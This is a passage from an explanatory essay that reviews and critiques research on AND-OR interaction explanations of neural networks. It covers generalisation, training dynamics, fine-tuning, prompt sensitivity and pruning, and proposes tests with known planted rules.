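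Zhang and colleagues tested which interactions carry over to new data by dividing the Tiny-ImageNet training set into two halves and training a VGG-16 classifier on each. They treated the second half as test data. They counted an interaction in the first network as generalisable if it was also salient, with the same sign, in the second. They then calculated what share of the total interaction strength at each order was generalisable.

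The share was above 70% for single features and 32.75% for sixth-order interactions. It was higher for positive interactions (42.7%) than for negative ones (31.6%). The researchers conclude that simple patterns generalise better than complex ones.

The fall from 70% to 33% is hard to interpret on its own because chance agreement also depends on the order. Suppose there are ten features, and eight are salient individually in each network. Two unrelated networks would then agree on 80% of them, or 40% if the signs also had to match. At order six, there are 420 possible AND and OR terms. If ten are salient in each network, unrelated networks would agree on only about 1% of them with matching signs. With these invented but plausible numbers, 33% at order six is much further above chance, in relative terms, than 70% at order one. High-order interactions are less reliable individually, but a third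 of their strength recurs in a separately trained network, which is hard to attribute to noise.

### How the interactions change during training

*Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tracked the interactions of image, text and point-cloud networks throughout training. Before training, medium-order interactions dominated. In the first phase of training, medium- and high-order interactions shrank and low-order ones grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of higher and higher order. This phase began at about the time the gap between training loss and test loss started to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

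The August 2026 study found the same pattern in a VGG-16 network trained for 256 epochs (passes through the data). After eight epochs, most of the interaction strength was in single features and pairs, and much of it was already generalisable.

If all 1,024 outputs for ten features were independent and random, the typical size of a Harsanyi interaction would grow with its order. The number of possible groups peaks at order five, so together these effects would make the total strength largest at order six. The first phase therefore looks like the removal of random structure.

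Ren and colleagues model the second phase mathematically. They treat training on one input as a regression towards the interactions of the finished network, and assume that noise in the parameters makes each interaction switch on imprecisely. The resulting noise in an interaction of order k has variance 2ᵏσ², where σ² falls as training proceeds. This noise acts as a ridge penalty that grows quickly with the order.

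We can see the mechanism by fitting one interaction in isolation. An AND over k features is active on a share 2⁻ᵏ of the masked inputs. If its final weight is w\*, the best weight under noise minimises

$$2^{-k}(w^* - w)^2 + 2^k\sigma^2 w^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w = \frac{w^*}{1 + 4^k\sigma^2}$$

The table shows how much of the final weight the network would have learned at three noise levels.

| Noise level σ² | Order 1 | Order 3 | Order 6 |
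|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 61% | 2% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 71% |

High-order interactions are rarely active and have more noise, so they appear last. When all the interactions were fitted together, the model closely matched the distribution over orders in real networks at different stages of training. However, Ren and colleagues took the final interactions from the trained network and chose the σ² that gave the best match at each stage. The model therefore explains the sequence in which interactions can appear, but it doesn't predict when they appear or whether they will harm accuracy on new data.

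*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports strong interactions at low and high orders and weak ones in between, from early in training to the end. This need not contradict the pattern above, because the paper defines "order" differently, as the number of other features visible when the joint effect of a pair is measured. A single AND of two words has the same effect in every context, so it contributes equally to all of the paper's orders.

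Part of the U-shaped curve may also come from averaging. For a pair of features out of ten, there is only one context in which none of the other eight is visible and one in which all of them are, but there are 70 in which four are. If the outputs were random, the average effect over 70 contexts would be about an eighth as large as the effect in a single context. The curve alone therefore doesn't show that interactions in medium-sized contexts are hard for networks to learn.

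Deng and colleagues added a term to the training loss that encouraged or suppressed interactions in contexts of a chosen size. Networks that relied on small contexts generalised better and were more robust to adversarial changes, while those that relied on large contexts fitted the training data better. Because the experiment deliberately changed the interactions, it is stronger evidence of a link between interactions and generalisation than watching both change during ordinary training.

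### Fine-tuning

In 2026, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used interactions to study how language models respond to fine-tuning, prompt changes and pruning. They fine-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on datasets about emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions. At each stage, they divided the salient interactions into those that had survived from the original model, those that had disappeared and those that were new.

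Most of the interactions that disappeared did so within the first 1,000 training steps. The lost interactions were mostly high-order, and their positive and negative effects nearly cancelled. Almost none of them occurred in a second language model with a different architecture. The surviving interactions were mostly low-order, and in most cases more than half of their strength was shared with the second model. Later in training, many new high-order interactions appeared, whose effects also largely cancelled, while the gap between training and test loss grew.

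The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise for a short time and then overfits, and they suggest using interactions to decide when to stop fine-tuning. To support this, they show that the surviving interactions alone predict the target token better than the lost ones or those that appear late. That result partly follows from the cancellation. If a group of effects adds up to about zero in log odds, it gives every token a probability of about 50%, so it can't predict much.

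The surviving interactions also kept growing stronger after the first 1,000 steps, so later training did more than add noise. Since the loss on held-out examples already shows when a model starts to overfit, interactions would need to reveal overfitting earlier or more clearly to justify the much greater computation they require. They may still help explain what changed.

### Prompt sensitivity

A language model's answer can change when only the prompt's formatting changes, for example from "Answers" to "ANSWERS". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open models on multiple-choice questions, using five templates that differed in details such as capital letters and separators. The features were the words of the question and the options, and the template was always visible.

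In one question about which animal does not lay eggs, changing the template barely affected the weight of the interaction between "lay" and "eggs", which went from 0.62 to 0.61, but the weight of the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. In examples where the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the salient interactions were still unstable, meaning they changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half. When the answer changed, only 2.7% to 6.8% were stable.

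To compare models, the researchers divide the change in each weight by the average of its two absolute values. An unchanged weight scores 0, a doubled one scores 0.67, and one that changes sign always scores 2. Average scores ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B, so even the most stable model's weights changed a lot. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

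Sensitivity was lower in models that were instruction-tuned, larger, or dense rather than mixture-of-experts (which send each token through only some of the network's parts), and when the prompt included worked examples. One example usually brought the largest improvement. All four factors mainly stabilised the low-order interactions, which were already the most stable. The main results also held for open-ended tasks and for paraphrased instructions.

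Comparing the estimated weights across templates reveals changes that a comparison of answers would miss, but these changes don't prove that the model reasons differently each time. Some of the instability may come from the choice between equally short AND-OR explanations. A useful control would be to fit the same prompt twice from different starting points and calculate the same score. We could then subtract the instability that the template didn't cause.

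### Pruning

Pruning removes parameters from a trained network to make it smaller. In September 2026, Li and colleagues pruned two image classifiers step by step and measured how much of the original interaction strength remained. They classed orders one to three as low and the rest as high.

| Stage | Parameters removed by the end (ResNet-56, VGG-19) | Accuracy at the end | Low-order strength left | High-order strength left |
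|---|---|---|---|---|
| early | 14.6%, 59.8% | about 92% | 82% | 30% |
| middle | 39.7%, 77.4% | about 10% | 10% | 1% |
| late | 50.2%, 99.2% | about 10% | 10% | 1% |

In the early stage, the networks lost most of their high-order interactions without becoming less accurate. When the low-order interactions disappeared, accuracy fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

Li and colleagues then removed individual blocks or reduced the hidden dimensions of twelve networks, including four language models. When these changes did little damage, about 70% of the strength of the low-order interactions remained, compared with 40% when they did serious damage. The seriously damaging changes also eliminated about 35% of the generalisable interactions, while the others eliminated about 10%.

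The experiment doesn't establish that the loss of low-order interactions is "the direct cause" of the lower performance, although Li and colleagues call it that. Pruning changes the network's outputs, and accuracy and the interactions both depend on those outputs, so they will tend to deteriorate together. Li and colleagues also note that they haven't proved why low-order interactions survive pruning better.

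### Why low-order interactions look stable

In all these studies, low-order interactions are more likely than high-order ones to persist when the network, prompt or parameters change. Much of this difference may come from how we calculate the weights. Small independent changes in the outputs affect high-order weights much more than low-order ones, so a high-order weight can change sign even when no output changes much.

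The group usually interprets unstable high-order interactions as noise in the network's reasoning, but they could also be small irregularities that the alternating sum has magnified. Fourier coefficients would help distinguish these possibilities, because independent changes in the outputs affect them equally at every order. If high-order Fourier coefficients also disappeared first under pruning, the case that simple and complex patterns really differ would be much stronger.

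Nearly all of this evidence comes from Quanshi Zhang's group. Qin and colleagues work at a different university, but their senior author has also published with the group. The studies cover many architectures and datasets, which is a strength, but they often use the same fitting procedure and the same definition of a salient interaction. A weakness in either would affect most of the results.

### From behaviour to internal computation

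Ren and colleagues accept that a close match between two models' outputs "cannot fully guarantee" that the models use the same patterns. They also write that a network can have an AND interaction even if no neuron represents it. In their view, the interaction belongs to the function that the whole network computes.

Zhang and colleagues point out that interactions transfer between inputs and networks, whereas individual neurons don't transfer in a similar way, and suggest that interactions may therefore be more fundamental. But part of this advantage comes from labeling interactions by the input features they involve. We can look for the interaction between "not" and "bad" in any network that reads the same sentence, while the matching neuron in another network, if there is one, could be anywhere. The comparison shows that interactions are convenient for describing what networks have in common,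 but it doesn't show that they are the steps of the computation.

The group also concedes that its explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function", but argues that a description can be useful without being the only one. That seems right to me for questions about behaviour, such as which words the answer jointly depends on. Such a description doesn't help us find which part of the network to repair.

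The weights support limited causal claims. Masking a word is an experiment, so we can say how much removing "not" would change the score of "not bad film", given a particular baseline. We can't infer what would happen if we replaced "not" with "hardly", or added a sentence, because no mask tests those changes.

People may also see more meaning in a group of features than the weight supports. Li and Zhang found that the handle, front wheel and front frame usually had a negative joint weight for the class "motorbike". The weight may be negative because these parts also suggest a bicycle, or because it corrects for smaller interactions that count the same evidence twice. Both explanations are plausible, and the weight is consistent with either. Zhang and colleagues describe interactions in text as roughly like phrases that the network has learned, but they warn that these may differ from human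 intuition. To check whether people are reading too much into the groups, we could show them real groups mixed with random groups of the same size and see whether they find the random ones just as meaningful.

### Tests with known rules

We can learn more from networks for which we already know part of the answer. Li and Zhang trained image classifiers to separate birds from background, then coloured every bird blue and every background red, so that colour alone was enough to solve the task. The share of interaction strength belonging to groups of patches usually became low, as it should if the networks had stopped combining patches into shapes. However, the test checked only a total, not whether the method found a specific rule.

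They also studied networks trained to recognise won games of tic-tac-toe, where the rule is an AND over three squares in a line. On boards won along the middle row or the right-hand column, they found that the same interaction usually had a similar effect from one board to another. A stricter test would count how often the winning line is the largest interaction, and how many unrelated groups of squares also have large weights. Even then, the test would compare the weights with the rule the network should have learned, which may differ from what it did learn.

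Planting a rule in the network itself would be a more decisive test. We could train a language model to change its answer whenever three particular words occur together, and train a second copy on the same text without the rule. The method should detect a third-order interaction among the three words in the first model but not in the second.

To test claims about internal computation, we need to change the internals. Zhang and colleagues contrast their method with research that traces circuits (sets of connected parts that carry out a particular task), but their experiments don't include a network with a known circuit. With such a network, we could disable one part at a time and recalculate the interactions. If disabling a part removed one specific interaction and left the rest unchanged, we would have evidence that this part produces it. Li and colleagues did a rough version of this experiment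 by pruning individual blocks, but they report totals for each order of interaction, not which interactions disappear. Disabling the special unit in either of our two small networks changes the pair's weight from 6 to 0. The weights of the single words stay at −1 and −3 in the first network but become 5 and 3 in the second, so this experiment distinguishes two mechanisms that masking cannot.
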